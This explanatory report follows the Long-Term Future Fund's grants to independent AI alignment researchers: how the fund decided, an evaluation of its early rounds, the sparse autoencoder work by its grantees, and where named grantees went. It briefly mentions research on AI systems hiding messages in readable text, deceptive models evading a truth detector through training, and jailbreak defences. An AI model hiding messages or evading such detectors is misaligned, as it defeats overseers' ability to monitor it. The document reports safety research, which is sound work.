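# What became of the independent alignment researchers funded by the Long-Term Future Fund

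## The fund, its grants to individuals, and what the public record shows

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a charitable fund that pooled donations and, from 2017 to 2026, made mostly small grants to people and projects that might lower the risk of a global catastrophe. It was part of EA Funds, a grantmaking body within effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. Its remit included pandemics, but in later years most of the money went to work on risks from AI.

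Many of the recipients were independent alignment researchers. They worked on getting AI systems to do what people intend, and they lived on a grant instead of a salary from an employer. Some had years of research experience, while others wanted a few months to find out whether research suited them.

When the managers closed the fund in August 2026, EA Funds put its lifetime total at more than 820 grants and just under $35 million, an average of a little under $42,700 a grant. In the fund's report on the eleven months to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues listed one grant of $500 for a student's laptop and another of $275,000 for a platform for studying the inner workings of language models. The $35 million also includes grants to organisations and to work on biosecurity and forecasting, so alignment researchers received less than that.

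Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, noted that the fund gave mostly to established organisations in its first two rounds, under Nick Beckstead, and then evaluated the more speculative rounds that followed.

### Who decided

A few fund managers made the decisions, and nearly all of them had another job. When the Long-Term Future Fund held a public question session in December 2020, it had five managers, all volunteers: Matt Wage, Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Adam Gleave and Asya Bergal. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal (2023) wrote that managers generally put in three to ten hours a week, and that EA Funds had one full-time employee, Caleb Parikh.

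This was partly by design. Parikh explained in the closing statement, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), that the fund wanted the judgement of people who spent most of their time on the sort of work they were funding. The arrangement also delayed decisions, and a former manager, replying to Bergal, added that busy managers leaned on their personal networks, so applicants they already knew of were much more likely to get money. This matters when tracing grantees' later careers, because some had useful connections before they got the grant.

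In April 2019, the fund's managers voted independently and then reached a consensus through discussion. Their decisions were only recommendations, which the Centre for Effective Altruism checked before any money was paid out (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). By August 2023, one manager took the lead on each application and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average exceeded a threshold. According to *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023), that threshold had historically been between 2.0 and 2.5 but had risen to 2.9 because of a shortage of donations.

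In practice a decision could rest on very few people. Bergal wrote that by 2023 only one manager looked at most applications, with Bergal giving a second opinion. When one manager was very keen and the rest were lukewarm, the fund tended to approve the grant. Zhang and colleagues defended this as hits-based giving, which means funding many risky projects in the expectation that a few large successes will justify the rest. On that view, one manager's excitement is a better sign of future success than mild approval from all of them.

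The fund's grantmaking also grew. In 2020 it received 211 applications and funded 34, for about $1.3 million. From March 2022 to March 2023 it received 878 and funded 263, for about $9.1 million. Nearly a third of all the grants the fund has made date from that one year, so many of the researchers are still early in their careers.

### Why pay individuals at all

The LTFF funded individuals mostly because hardly anyone else did. Parikh recalled that few funders made grants in AI safety in 2017, and Bergal counted the LTFF among the first to make small ones to individuals. Larger funders had practical reasons not to make such grants. In *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* (2024), the fund manager Linchuan Zhang pointed out that most major funders would not make grants below a few hundred thousand dollars, while others opened applications only at certain times or wanted a long track record. Such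 funders don't suit someone who needs $30,000 to live on for six months. Grants to individuals are also legally awkward, which Parikh gave as one reason for stepping away in 2026.

Open Philanthropy, a large foundation whose AI safety grants were mostly too big for individuals, had historically supplied about 40% of the LTFF's money, so some of its funding reached individuals through the smaller fund.

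At the question session, Gleave also argued that employers are reasonably risk-averse, because firing people hurts morale and trial periods take up supervisors' time. They therefore tend not to hire a candidate who might be excellent but might not work out at all. A grant lets that person work independently for a while and build a portfolio to show the next employer. Gleave called this a kind of "bridge" funding. Bergal agreed with a questioner that AI safety had too few openings for everyone who could do the work, which makes a rejection weak evidence about the applicant.

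He was much less enthusiastic about working independently as a long-term arrangement. He thought it was hard to do great work alone, and wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant. Some of his colleagues worried more about bad incentives inside institutions, especially universities, and were more willing to fund people outside them. A participant in the discussion objected that the founders of the existing AI safety organisations had had no mentors in the field either.

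### What the grants paid for

An alignment researcher could get roughly five kinds of grant. The examples below all come from the report by Zhang and colleagues.

| Kind of grant | Recipient and date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research stipend | John Wentworth, January 2024 | $200,000 | A year of continued research on "natural abstractions", high-level concepts that very different minds might all arrive at |
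| Career transition grant | Dillon Bowen, March 2024 | $30,000 | Six months to move into AI safety while working on projects in the field |
| PhD support | Cole Wyeth, November 2023 | $50,000 | A year of tuition and living costs for a computer science PhD at the University of Waterloo |
| MATS extension | Arjun Panickssery, March 2024 | $34,100 | Four months on what it means for safety if language models can recognise themselves |
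| Project for others | Brian Tan, December 2023 | $61,460 | Nine months of WhiteBox Research, a pilot training programme in Manila |

MATS, formerly SERI MATS, is a research training programme for people with technical skills and some grounding in AI safety. An experienced mentor guides each scholar through a research project, often the scholar's first relevant paper. In an extension, a scholar continues the work for some months after the main programme, building a record while applying for jobs. The LTFF was an obvious source of funding for extensions, and Zhang wrote in 2024 that more than two-thirds of the scholars in a typical MATS cohort applied to it.

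The grants work out to $5,000 a month for Bowen, about $8,500 for Panickssery and about $16,700 for Wentworth. Tan's grant instead paid people to teach mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations by which a neural network produces its outputs, so much of its effect would show up in the trainees' careers.

The types of grant overlap. In 2021, for example, Adam Shimi received $60,000 that was both a research stipend and a career transition grant. It funded a year of independent alignment research, and its stated aim was to help him move into the field from theoretical computer science.

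### Where people went, what they produced, what the grant changed

After their grants, most grantees' careers fit one of five outcomes. A job at an AI company means any role at a firm that develops AI systems, on its safety team or elsewhere. Nonprofit work means joining or founding a nonprofit. An academic post can be anything from a PhD place to a professorship. Continued independent work means working without an employer, on further grants or the person's own money. Leaving the field means that the public record shows a move to work unconnected with AI safety; a lack of recent information does not count. People can pass through several of these outcomes in a few years, so how a person is classified can depend on the date of the check.

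None of the five is a success or a failure in itself, and the managers' reasons for funding people conflict here. If a grant is meant as a bridge to a job, then a job at an AI company is the intended result. But Zhang also wanted the fund to support researchers outside the companies as a check on them, since people who hope to work at a company may be slower to criticise it. By that standard, the field loses an independent researcher when a grantee takes such a job.

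Where a grantee went, what the funded work produced and what the grant changed are separate questions. The LTFF gave Gabriel Mukobi $40,680 towards a master's degree in computer science at Stanford, for work on the technical side of AI governance. Several publications came out of the funded period, and four of the six PhD programmes he applied to accepted him. It is harder to tell what the grant changed. Mukobi told the fund that it let him give his time to study and research instead of part-time jobs, and he finished in March instead of June. But he might have got the PhD offers anyway, since he already had top marks, research internships and a student alignment group he had started, all of which the fund had cited as reasons to back him.

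The last question is what would have happened without the money. In the payout report *May 2021: Long-Term Future Fund Grants*, Gleave wrote that most talented people find money for a PhD somewhere, so he expected that the fund's PhD grants had most often just let someone start sooner. He saw a stronger case for Amon Elders, who received $250,000 for a PhD in Britain, because the rules after Brexit had excluded Elders from most of the usual funding. Two grantees can therefore end up in similar posts even though the grant helped one much more than the other, and readers cannot tell which from their CVs alone.

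### Gaps in the record

Up to 2021 the fund explained many of its choices at length. For some grants in the May 2021 report, a manager wrote several paragraphs on the case for the person, the doubts, and what might go wrong. Later readers can use write-ups like these to compare what happened with what the manager hoped for.

As applications piled up, Bergal stopped requiring detailed reports, and a public database replaced them. She had hoped that individual managers would keep writing up their grants voluntarily, but later admitted that this was never going to happen without a push from her. EA Funds' *Grants Database* lists 1,591 grants from 2017 to 2025 across all the EA Funds, not only the LTFF.

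Payout reports resumed in 2023 with less detail. The one by Zhang and colleagues discusses seven grants in some detail, with a warning that these are probably not typical, and gives most of the others one line each in a table. Those lines are usually the applicants' own descriptions from when they applied, so they show what the applicants planned to do over the next six months but not whether they did it.

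The fund's private files also had gaps. In *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, Giving What We Can (2023) recommended the LTFF to donors but saw room for improvement in the quantity, diversity and quality of the reasoning it recorded. The managers also had little time for grantees after paying out the grants. In October 2023, while looking for a full-time chair, the fund acknowledged that it could not regularly give grantees detailed feedback.

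Names also began to disappear from the public reports. In November 2021 EA Funds announced, in *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees*, that applicants could decline to have a public report, and that declining would very rarely affect an individual's chances of getting a grant. Bergal explained to EA Funds donors that some people had not been applying because they did not want a public report. They might worry about future job prospects or be asking for mental health support. Several donors disliked the change. One suggested publishing the sum and purpose without the name, and another feared that donations would go into "mysterious black holes".

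From January 2022 to April 2023, 11% of the money the fund recommended went to grants it did not report publicly. From May 2023 to March 2024, 25 grantees, who received $790,251 in total, asked for anonymity, so the fund's report gives the amount and purpose of their grants but not their names. Another 13, who received $529,819, asked to be left out of public reports entirely. The two groups received $1.32 million, about a quarter of the $5.36 million the fund paid out in that period. The 13 unreported grants averaged about $40,800, compared with $38,000 for all grants paid.

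A list of named grantees is therefore a skewed sample of the people the fund supported, and it may leave out people who did very well as well as people who did badly. Parikh, answering a question under the 2024 report, said that the "EA brand" made it difficult to publicise grants in AI policy, so people who went on to government or policy work are probably under-represented. Technical researchers are missing too, since at least nine of the 25 anonymous grants paid for technical AI safety research or study, including $63,242 for a six-month move into alignment and the $275,000 interpretability platform. Zhang suspected that some grantees asked for anonymity just because a public funding source can be annoying, a reason unrelated to how their work went.

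Some named grantees are far easier to follow than others. Researchers at AI companies and universities tend to appear on papers and staff pages, while someone who goes back to ordinary software engineering has no particular reason to announce it. Any percentage based on named grantees with visible careers will therefore probably overstate how many stayed in the field. In 2024, Zhang suggested thinking of people one respects in AI safety and searching for their names together with "LTFF". This will turn up plenty of grantees who did well, but it can't give a success rate because it starts from the people who are still around.

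Treating a lack of public results as failure would also be a mistake. Sempere was inclined to do so at first, but followed up on some of the grants and learned that a few had led to work that was unpublished or hard to find.

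## Grants of 2018 to 2021: early grantees and the first outside evaluation

By April 2019 the LTFF was mostly funding individuals. The Long-Term Future Fund's payout report *April 2019* (2019) lists 21 grants worth $875,150, and 18 of them went to named people. Most of them wanted to do other work than alignment research, such as forecasting, running workshops or making videos. Five received money for their own technical research or study in alignment, a total of $130,000, or about 15% of the round.

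### What the managers hoped for in April 2019

Alex Turner was a third-year PhD student in computer science who supported himself by teaching. He asked for $30,000 so that he could spend that time on research. The summer before, he had developed attainable utility preservation, a way to limit an AI system's side effects. Roughly, the system loses points for actions that change how well it could pursue other goals. The method was intended to let a machine told to make paperclips make a few thousand of them and leave the rest of the world alone.

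Oliver Habryka, the manager who recommended the grant, thought this kind of work was very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems of alignment, and various other researchers had told him the same. But he liked the way Turner worked. Turner had read and publicly reviewed a large number of maths textbooks, started on open problems long before he had finished studying, and asked for criticism early. Other researchers whose judgement Habryka trusted were excited about the work itself, and he wrote that without them he probably wouldn't have recommended the grant, or at least not one this large.

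The fund gave Turner another $30,000 in September 2020 to study when and why AI designs seek power over their environment, and a third grant of $30,000 in 2021. In the May 2021 report, EA Funds reprinted Habryka's view from the second grant. He was still sceptical, but Turner's results had made him substantially more open to insights from this line of research.

Habryka said the grant he felt least confident about was probably the one to Orpheus Lummis, who got $10,000 to study machine learning and AI safety before starting a PhD. The plan included textbooks, programming well-known algorithms from scratch, a reading group in Montreal and a public index of safety papers. The fund had already paid Lummis to run an AI safety event, and Habryka was happy with how that went, but he hadn't had time to look into the references. He was comfortable with fewer checks because the grant was the smallest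 of the round and seemed unlikely to do any harm.

A $25,000 grant in Johannes Heidecke's name funded AI Safety Camp, where newcomers to alignment work on a project in a team. Because the grant did not pay for his own research, what he did later is weak evidence about the results of funding researchers. The camp's effects would show up in its participants' careers. Before the fund gave the camp $85,000 in 2021, Habryka surveyed some past participants and talked to alumni who had gone on to do promising work. Some reported very substantial benefits and none reported substantial harm. He still thought the camp offered too little mentoring.

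The last three of the five grants, at $30,000 each, were for "deconfusion" research, which tries to work out what the basic ideas in a field mean before anyone builds on them:

- Nikhil Kunapuli planned to study safe exploration, meaning how a system can try new things without disaster, by looking at how ecosystems survive new mutations.
- Anand Srinivasan wanted a way to prove what a given AI system can and cannot represent internally. The Go-playing program AlphaGo, for example, can represent positions on a Go board but not a plan to take over the world.
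- David Girardo was looking for the mathematical building blocks of hierarchical abstractions.

Alex Zhu, then a fund manager, gave almost the same brief reasons for funding all three. He found their research directions promising and learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with them. He also disclosed that he and Srinivasan had founded a software company together. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies alignment, were to assess the quality of the work. Outsiders had much less information for judging these grants than they had for Turner's, because his ideas were already public and the fund manager who handled his grant had set out the case against them.

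### The argument in the comments

The Long-Term Future Fund also posted the round on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, where it drew more than 180 comments. Much of the argument was about a plan to spend $28,000 on copies of a Harry Potter fan fiction for maths olympiad contestants, which a private donor eventually paid for. But several objections apply directly to independent researchers.

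A commenter wanted the $20,000 grant for Connor Flexman's independent research defined much more concretely before the fund paid it. Habryka replied that he mainly expected Flexman to work with another researcher on studying how experts pass on their skills, but wanted him to feel free to switch if that didn't work out. It is reasonable to give a researcher that freedom, but it makes the grant hard to evaluate later because there is no fixed plan to compare the results with.

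Others worried about personal connections. Habryka had said that he rejected some good plans because he couldn't assess the applicant without a lot of extra time, and that this was probably why the list leaned towards people the managers had dealt with before. One reader called this very unfortunate and didn't want a grant to depend on living near a manager or knowing one. Habryka answered that he had never interacted directly with about six of the 14 grantees he wrote up. He gave a lot of weight to recommendations from people he trusted and to applicants' public writing.

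He also said that vetting a stranger properly took at least five extra hours and often ten, and he estimated 250 to 500 hours in total for a round of about 100 applications. He expected the average grant to do more harm than good without that work. A critic thought it was reasonable to ask two people to work full-time for a month when nearly $1 million was at stake, but the managers had other jobs, so this didn't happen.

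The managers had also disagreed about how to decide. Their first method, scoring every application and then discussing the scores, tended to favour grants that everyone thought were vaguely good and nobody was excited about. Partway through, they let each manager allocate 15% of the budget unless a colleague vetoed the choice, and pooled their preferences for the rest. The switch changed very little, adding one grant and removing another, though it should have helped unusual candidates with one strong supporter.

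A reader asked whether the fund planned to follow up with its grantees, and what success would look like for each grant. Habryka said he would like to follow up, but the managers didn't have the time. For now, he expected to look back at a grant only when the same person applied for another.

### Backing a researcher more than once

The fund's own record of what happened next therefore mainly covers people who came back for more funding. John Wentworth is the clearest case. His first grant was $30,000 to develop a theory of abstraction. Habryka explained in his report on the November 2019 round that Wentworth had proposed research directions at a MIRI summer programme that excited researchers there, and that several leading people in the field had commented positively on his posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion.

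Wentworth's next grant, $35,000 in 2021, was for testing his idea of natural abstractions. If trained AI systems naturally form the concepts that people use, aligning them could be much easier. Four of the six managers gave the application the highest possible score. Evan Hubinger, a MIRI researcher serving as a guest manager, wrote in the EA Funds report that he would have supported Wentworth even if he hadn't found this project exciting. He wanted people who had done good work to have a kind of tenure, so that they could follow their own judgement. Wentworth received another $200,000 in January 2024, which brought the total for these three grants to $265,000.

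Both managers were betting on the person more than on the project. In his case for Turner, Habryka was encouraging a student to continue. Hubinger went further and treated independent research as something a person might do for years.

Adam Gleave was much more reluctant to fund long-term independent research. When he became a fund manager, the Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020) described him as a PhD candidate working on AI safety at Berkeley, so he knew the academic alternative firsthand. He still had the doubts he had raised in the 2020 question session, and in 2021 he wrote that he set a fairly high bar for such research.

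He nevertheless recommended Shimi's $60,000 grant, for three reasons. Shimi had just finished a PhD in the theory of distributed computing, so he already knew how to research without much supervision. Hubinger, who stayed out of the vote, was mentoring him for about an hour a week, which gave him someone to answer to and a second opinion. And Shimi wanted to join an organisation eventually but was finding it particularly hard to get a position during the pandemic. Gleave also liked Shimi's literature review on what it means for a system to have goals. His main worry was that Shimi's earlier papers had only six citations, though they had appeared at reasonable conferences.

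So Shimi was hardly an exception to Gleave's rule at all. He wasn't really isolated, and he didn't plan to stay independent.

Richard Ngo's grant was more conventional. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) lists up to $150,000 for him to do a PhD on the analogy between the development of human intelligence and that of artificial general intelligence. A PhD provides the supervisor and colleagues that Gleave thought independent researchers lacked, but it costs the fund far more than a few months' stipend.

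Another guest manager, Daniel Eth, described the risks of isolation when he recommended a third grant for Tegan McCaslin, who was doing independent research on AI forecasting and strategy. He said a researcher working alone can drift away from what the field needs, may have nobody to point out mistakes early, and can produce good work that goes unread because no organisation passes it around. Eth thought McCaslin had not drifted but that her research got less attention than it deserved, and he suggested she post unfinished work more often.

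Joe Collman was working on AI safety via debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can spot the truth. The fund's report on its mid-2021 grants, *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021), includes fund manager Gleave's reasons for renewing Collman's funding despite slow progress. Collman had found a new problem with debate and a promising way to change its set-up, but he had little finished output for someone with several years of funding. Gleave gave him the benefit of the doubt because the problems were inherently risky, and said he would put more weight on concrete results next time.

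The table covers these four repeat grantees only as far as the fund's reports do. The reports do not document the jobs they have taken since, or the later careers of Heidecke, Lummis, Ngo and Shimi.

| Grantee | Grants | First project | Latest project in these reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Turner | $30,000 (2019), $30,000 (2020), $30,000 (2021) | Limiting side effects, during a PhD | Completing the formal theory of side effects |
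| John Wentworth | $30,000 (2019), $35,000 (2021), $200,000 (2024) | A theory of abstraction | A further year on natural abstractions |
| Joe Collman | $10,000 (2019), a second grant (2020), $35,000 (2021) | Learning the field and studying debate | Using AI assistance to extend human oversight |
| Tegan McCaslin | $30,000 (2019), $40,000 (2019), $80,401 (2021) | AI forecasting and strategy | The same, including comparisons of evolution and machine learning |

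All four were still doing research when the fund last reported on them, but the way the table is made nearly guarantees that. People who took a job or gave up had less reason to reapply. A renewal shows that a manager looked at the earlier work and thought it worth continuing, which is useful evidence about these four but not about anyone else.

Some projects also passed from one grantee to another. In spring 2021 David Reber got $3,273 to build a working demonstration of a cautious AI agent that another researcher, Michael Cohen, had described in theory. A few months later Reber had stopped working with Cohen, and Bergal and colleagues reported a $28,320 grant to James Bernardi for the same project. Someone tracing only Reber would miss that the work continued.

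### Sempere's evaluation

In June 2021, Nuño Sempere published an evaluation of the fund's grants from November 2018 and April 2019. He tried to cover every grantee, including those who never returned to the fund. By then, the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. He was surprised that neither the fund nor one of its large donors had already done such an evaluation.

To keep the evaluation quick, he ran a brief search for each grantee on Google, the EA Forum and LessWrong, a discussion site popular with alignment researchers, and judged how the grant had gone. He mostly didn't contact the grantees. He evaluated 23 grants of all kinds and left out five more, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest.

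| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations. They accounted for only 41% of the money because the grants the evaluator could find little about were larger, averaging about $48,000 each, compared with about $30,000 for the eleven.

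If all six unknowns went badly, the share that met expectations stays at 48%. If all six went well, it rises to 17 of 23, or 74%. Leaving them out gives 11 of 17, or 65%, but this assumes that grantees who are hard to find online did about as well as the others, and there is no good reason to be confident of that. All three figures also depend on Sempere's other judgements, which he called fairly speculative.

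Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%, lower than any of these figures, but didn't show his calculation. He may have counted only the grants that did better than expected, which were six of the 17 he could judge, or 35%. That seems too strict, because a grant that did exactly what the managers hoped wouldn't count as a success. Sempere found the rate intuitively disappointing, but added that it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk.

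Readers disagreed about what the results meant. One thought that results this positive meant the fund wasn't taking enough risk. Another pointed out that the grants, excluding those with unknown outcomes, split almost evenly between better than expected, as expected and worse, as they would if the managers' expectations were about right.

The more serious objections were about what the categories measure. A commenter asked whose expectations Sempere meant. He replied that he judged each grant by whether it had achieved the purpose in the managers' write-up or something similarly valuable. A modest project could therefore beat expectations and still do less good than an ambitious one that fell short. Several people wanted a category for extreme successes, since under hits-based giving one of those could outweigh everything else. One of them noted that a single grant could have produced 99%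 of the value without the table showing it. Someone else asked for the same evaluation of other funders, because a success rate is hard to interpret without others to compare it with.

Readers couldn't check the individual judgements either, because Sempere kept most of them private. He expected some grantees to find a public verdict unfair or stressful, and thought a bad one might lead other people to treat them poorly. Most grantees had probably taken a risky bet that was worth taking, and a mistake by Sempere could do one of them real harm. He shared the full version with some of the fund's managers, a few of whom found it at least somewhat useful. He also saw the case for publishing and asked the community what it thought. At least one grantee from 2019 offered to have their evaluation made public.

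Sempere published verdicts on only two of the grants, neither of which paid for alignment research. One went to Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining alignment, and the other to Vyacheslav Matyuhin, who ran a community centre in Moscow. Miles's average views per video had grown from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere rated his grant more successful than expected, while noting that nobody knew whether the videos produced any researchers. He judged that Matyuhin's grant had gone as expected, relying partly on Matyuhin's own account.

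Sempere's general impressions are therefore the evaluation's only evidence about researchers. He thought that grantees with experience of the work they proposed did significantly better, and that individuals following a research direction mostly did visibly well. Those who didn't do well seemed to have had vaguer plans, though he admitted that he might be calling the plans vague because they hadn't worked. Only one of the grants was for learning new skills, so the evaluation provides almost no evidence about career transition grants, which became common later.

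The evaluation was also less independent than it looks. The Long-Term Future Fund had given Sempere $41,337 in November 2020 for research on forecasting and the long-term future. Ozzie Gooen, who suggested the evaluation, had received $70,000 in the April 2019 round and was a guest manager by 2021. Sempere left out the five grants where he saw a conflict of interest, and these ties don't make his judgements wrong. But both men knew the fund from the inside, and Gooen, who had read the private version, said that few of the results really surprised him.

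The executive director of EA Funds welcomed the work and raised the possibility of paying $2,000 for any future evaluation that forum readers rated highly enough, regardless of its conclusions.

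## Grants of 2022 to 2024: from training programmes to AI companies and new nonprofits

By 2022 the LTFF was making too many grants for anyone to look up every recipient, as Sempere had done for the early rounds. The first two rows of the table use Asya Bergal's figures from *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, and the last row uses figures from Zhang and colleagues.

| Period | Applications | Grants | Share accepted | Average grant |
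|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 211 | 34 | 16% | $38,000 |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | 30% | $35,000 |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 825 | 159 accepted, 141 paid | 19% | $38,000 |

The average grant stayed about the same size, so the growth came from funding more people. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported in *April 2023* (2023) that applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. Applications then fell to about 75 a month.

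The share of applicants who got money rose and then fell. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been large donors to effective altruist causes, collapsed in November 2022, and the fund raised its bar as money became scarce. By the fund's own ratings, the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. Applicants funded in spring 2022 therefore faced a lower bar than those funded in autumn 2023, which makes it hard to compare the two groups' later careers.

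### How MATS fed the fund

Many of the new applicants came through the MATS training programme, which the LTFF had helped build with a $316,000 grant in June 2022. Its mentors at that time included Evan Hubinger, a former LTFF fund manager, and John Wentworth, who received another $180,000 from the fund that September. With the three grants in the previous section, this brought his total to at least $445,000.

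Caleb Parikh wrote in the 2023 report that junior researchers had previously had very few chances to try alignment research, and that many of those chances were informal mentorships, sometimes started by a cold email. By the winter of 2022–23, MATS had 58 fellows and 17 mentors, according to its page about Wes Gurnee, an alumnus.

Parikh also saw a drawback. An intern at an organisation may be able to stay on in a job with a manager, but MATS scholars have fewer such routes. Those who wanted to continue needed funding, and most of a typical cohort sought it from the LTFF.

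In Zhang and colleagues' list of grants, at least 16 descriptions mention research during or after MATS. These grants total about $477,000, averaging roughly $30,000. They are only about one in nine of the grants in that period, but some applicants may not have mentioned the programme.

In March 2023, for example, the fund made a grant to Kaarel Hänni, Kay Kozaronek, Walter Laurito and Georgios Kaklamanos, who had asked for $167,480 to continue their MATS project for six months. They were extending a method for finding a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks whether a statement is true. Thomas Larsen, a guest manager, judged the application by asking whether the project would help with alignment if it worked, and how likely this team was to succeed.

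He was lukewarm on the first question. He thought the method might make deceptive models a little easier to notice but would not fix the underlying problem, because training a model against the detector would spoil the detector. On the second, he noted that none of the four had an established research record. But they had already produced reasonable work at MATS and had strong references from Wentworth and from Colin Burns, who had led the original research.

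Vetting strangers had been slow work for Oliver Habryka in 2019. MATS scholars had a recent project to show and often a mentor who had watched them work, which must have made vetting them easier. Matthew Gray, another guest manager, recommended $195,000 for Jessica Rumbelow to start an interpretability organisation, mainly because of her MATS research, which had uncovered strings of text that language models handled abnormally. The managers also judged other applicants against MATS graduates, and funded Gabriel Mukobi's master's degree after comparing him with graduates who were close to the funding threshold.

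### The sparse autoencoder grants

The best-known research from these grants was on sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a model's internal activity into parts people can interpret. Logan Smith, who publishes as Logan Riggs, received $40,000 from the LTFF every six months for two years. Hoagy Cunningham received $20,000 in October 2022 and $35,923 a year later.

Neither Smith nor Cunningham had started with this topic. Smith's first grant was for building language model tools to help alignment researchers, and another in September 2022 was for studying how rewards shape an AI system's values. Cunningham's first was for research on preventing AI systems from hiding messages in text that looks readable. Both then found something better to work on, much as Habryka had wanted grantees to be free to do in 2019.

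In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published the resulting paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. It starts from the problem that a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. One possible reason is that the model represents more concepts, or "features", than it has neurons, so it spreads each feature over many neurons.

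Their method was to train a second, much simpler network on the model's internal activity. At each point in a text, that activity is a list of numbers, x. The autoencoder turns x into a different list, c, which has one entry for each candidate feature, and then tries to rebuild x from c. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

where x̂ is the rebuilt version of x. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in c, which pushes most of them to zero, so the autoencoder has to explain each piece of activity with only a few features. The number α sets the balance between the two. For the smaller of the two models they mainly studied, x had 512 entries, and in the main comparison c had twice as many.

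To test the features, the researchers had GPT-4 read passages that activated a feature and describe what they had in common. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict how strongly other passages would activate the feature. The feature's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A feature for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, and one for legal terms scored 0.19.

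On average, the features scored well above single neurons and above the directions that standard statistical methods found, but the advantage was largest in the early layers and almost disappeared in the last. The autoencoder also lost information. When the researchers replaced one layer's activity with its reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

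A few weeks later, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published very similar research in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). Anthropic's team trained their autoencoders on 8 billion data points, while the independent team had used 5 to 50 million. The Anthropic paper acknowledged the independent one. Both teams had followed an earlier report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, as one of the independent authors explained in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*.

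Linchuan Zhang thought both teams' research was among the most meaningful progress in AI safety in 2023. A senior figure in technical AI safety who saw a private draft of the payout report strongly disagreed with its description of the independent work. This person thought Anthropic's paper was much more valuable because it had enough evidence to show that the method was worth extending, while the independent paper left this unsettled. Zhang found the argument plausible but "not overwhelmingly convincing", and admitted lacking the expertise to judge.

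The critic has a point about the evidence. Anthropic's researchers used far more data, found that this made the features clearer, and analysed 4,096 features from one run in detail. But their model had only one layer, while the independent team showed that the method could also work on ordinary, if small, language models with several layers. Other researchers have certainly used the independent paper, by Cunningham and colleagues, which had 1,062 citations by MATS's count. Some of them would presumably have taken up the method from Anthropic's paper alone.

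It is harder to argue that the field needed the grants to get sparse autoencoders. In the discussion under the comparison, a co-author called this a period of multiple discovery in which no one team is critical. Open Philanthropy also funded one author on the independent team, OpenAI provided model credits, and the cloud company CoreWeave supplied computing power. The LTFF's money probably helped the method arrive a little sooner, with a second team's results to support it.

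Zhang also believed that Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had paid to do this work. This is true of Cunningham, who was writing about evaluating such features in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) by August 2024, and about training sparse autoencoders for Anthropic in January 2025. A year later, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) described defences against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Cunningham led the work on the method and evaluation of probes, detectors that read a model's internal activity.

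The other two authors with LTFF grants stayed independent for at least a while. Smith received $40,000 in October 2023 to continue working on sparse autoencoders. Aidan Ewart got $7,929 that month for part-time interpretability research and $23,159 in March 2024 for a MATS extension on a different topic.

The fund then became stricter about funding mechanistic interpretability, because progress in the field, including work by the fund's own grantees, had attracted other funders and employers. Sparse autoencoders remain in use, and Anthropic's interpretability team called them a valuable tool in its June 2026 *Circuits Updates*.

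### Where other grantees went

Of 22 named grantees from the period, including these three, public sources confirm a later position for seven, but only three of those positions date from 2026. Four more have co-written research with people at Anthropic, which doesn't prove that they worked there. The late-2026 positions of the remaining 11 have not been checked, so their absence from the table doesn't indicate that they left the field.

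| Destination | Grantee | LTFF grants | Latest confirmed position or work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Hoagy Cunningham | $55,923 | Anthropic, January 2026 |
| AI company | Monte MacDiarmid | Part of $40,000 | Anthropic, 2025 |
| AI company | Callum McDougall | Part of $125,000 | Anthropic, March 2025 |
| Own organisation | Lisa Thiergart | Part of $40,000 | Founder and chief executive of Security Level 5, 2026 |
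| Own organisation | Marius Hobbhahn | $80,103 | Founder of Apollo Research, undated |
| Own organisation | Jessica Rumbelow | $195,000 | Founder of Leap Laboratories, undated |
| Government | Joseph Bloom | $50,000 | UK AI Security Institute, March 2026 |
| Employer unconfirmed | Avery Griffin | Part of $125,000, then $32,000 for two people | Co-author of a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, April 2025 |
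| Employer unconfirmed | Jan Kirchner | $10,000 | Co-author of a paper on hidden objectives, 2025 |
| Employer unconfirmed | Sam Marks | Part of $26,000 | Co-author of a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, November 2025 |
| Employer unconfirmed | Drake Thomas | $14,880 | Co-author of a paper from Anthropic and Redwood Research, 2025 |

Anthropic's staff are easier to find than most companies' because its papers have long author lists, so the table can't show that other companies hired fewer grantees.

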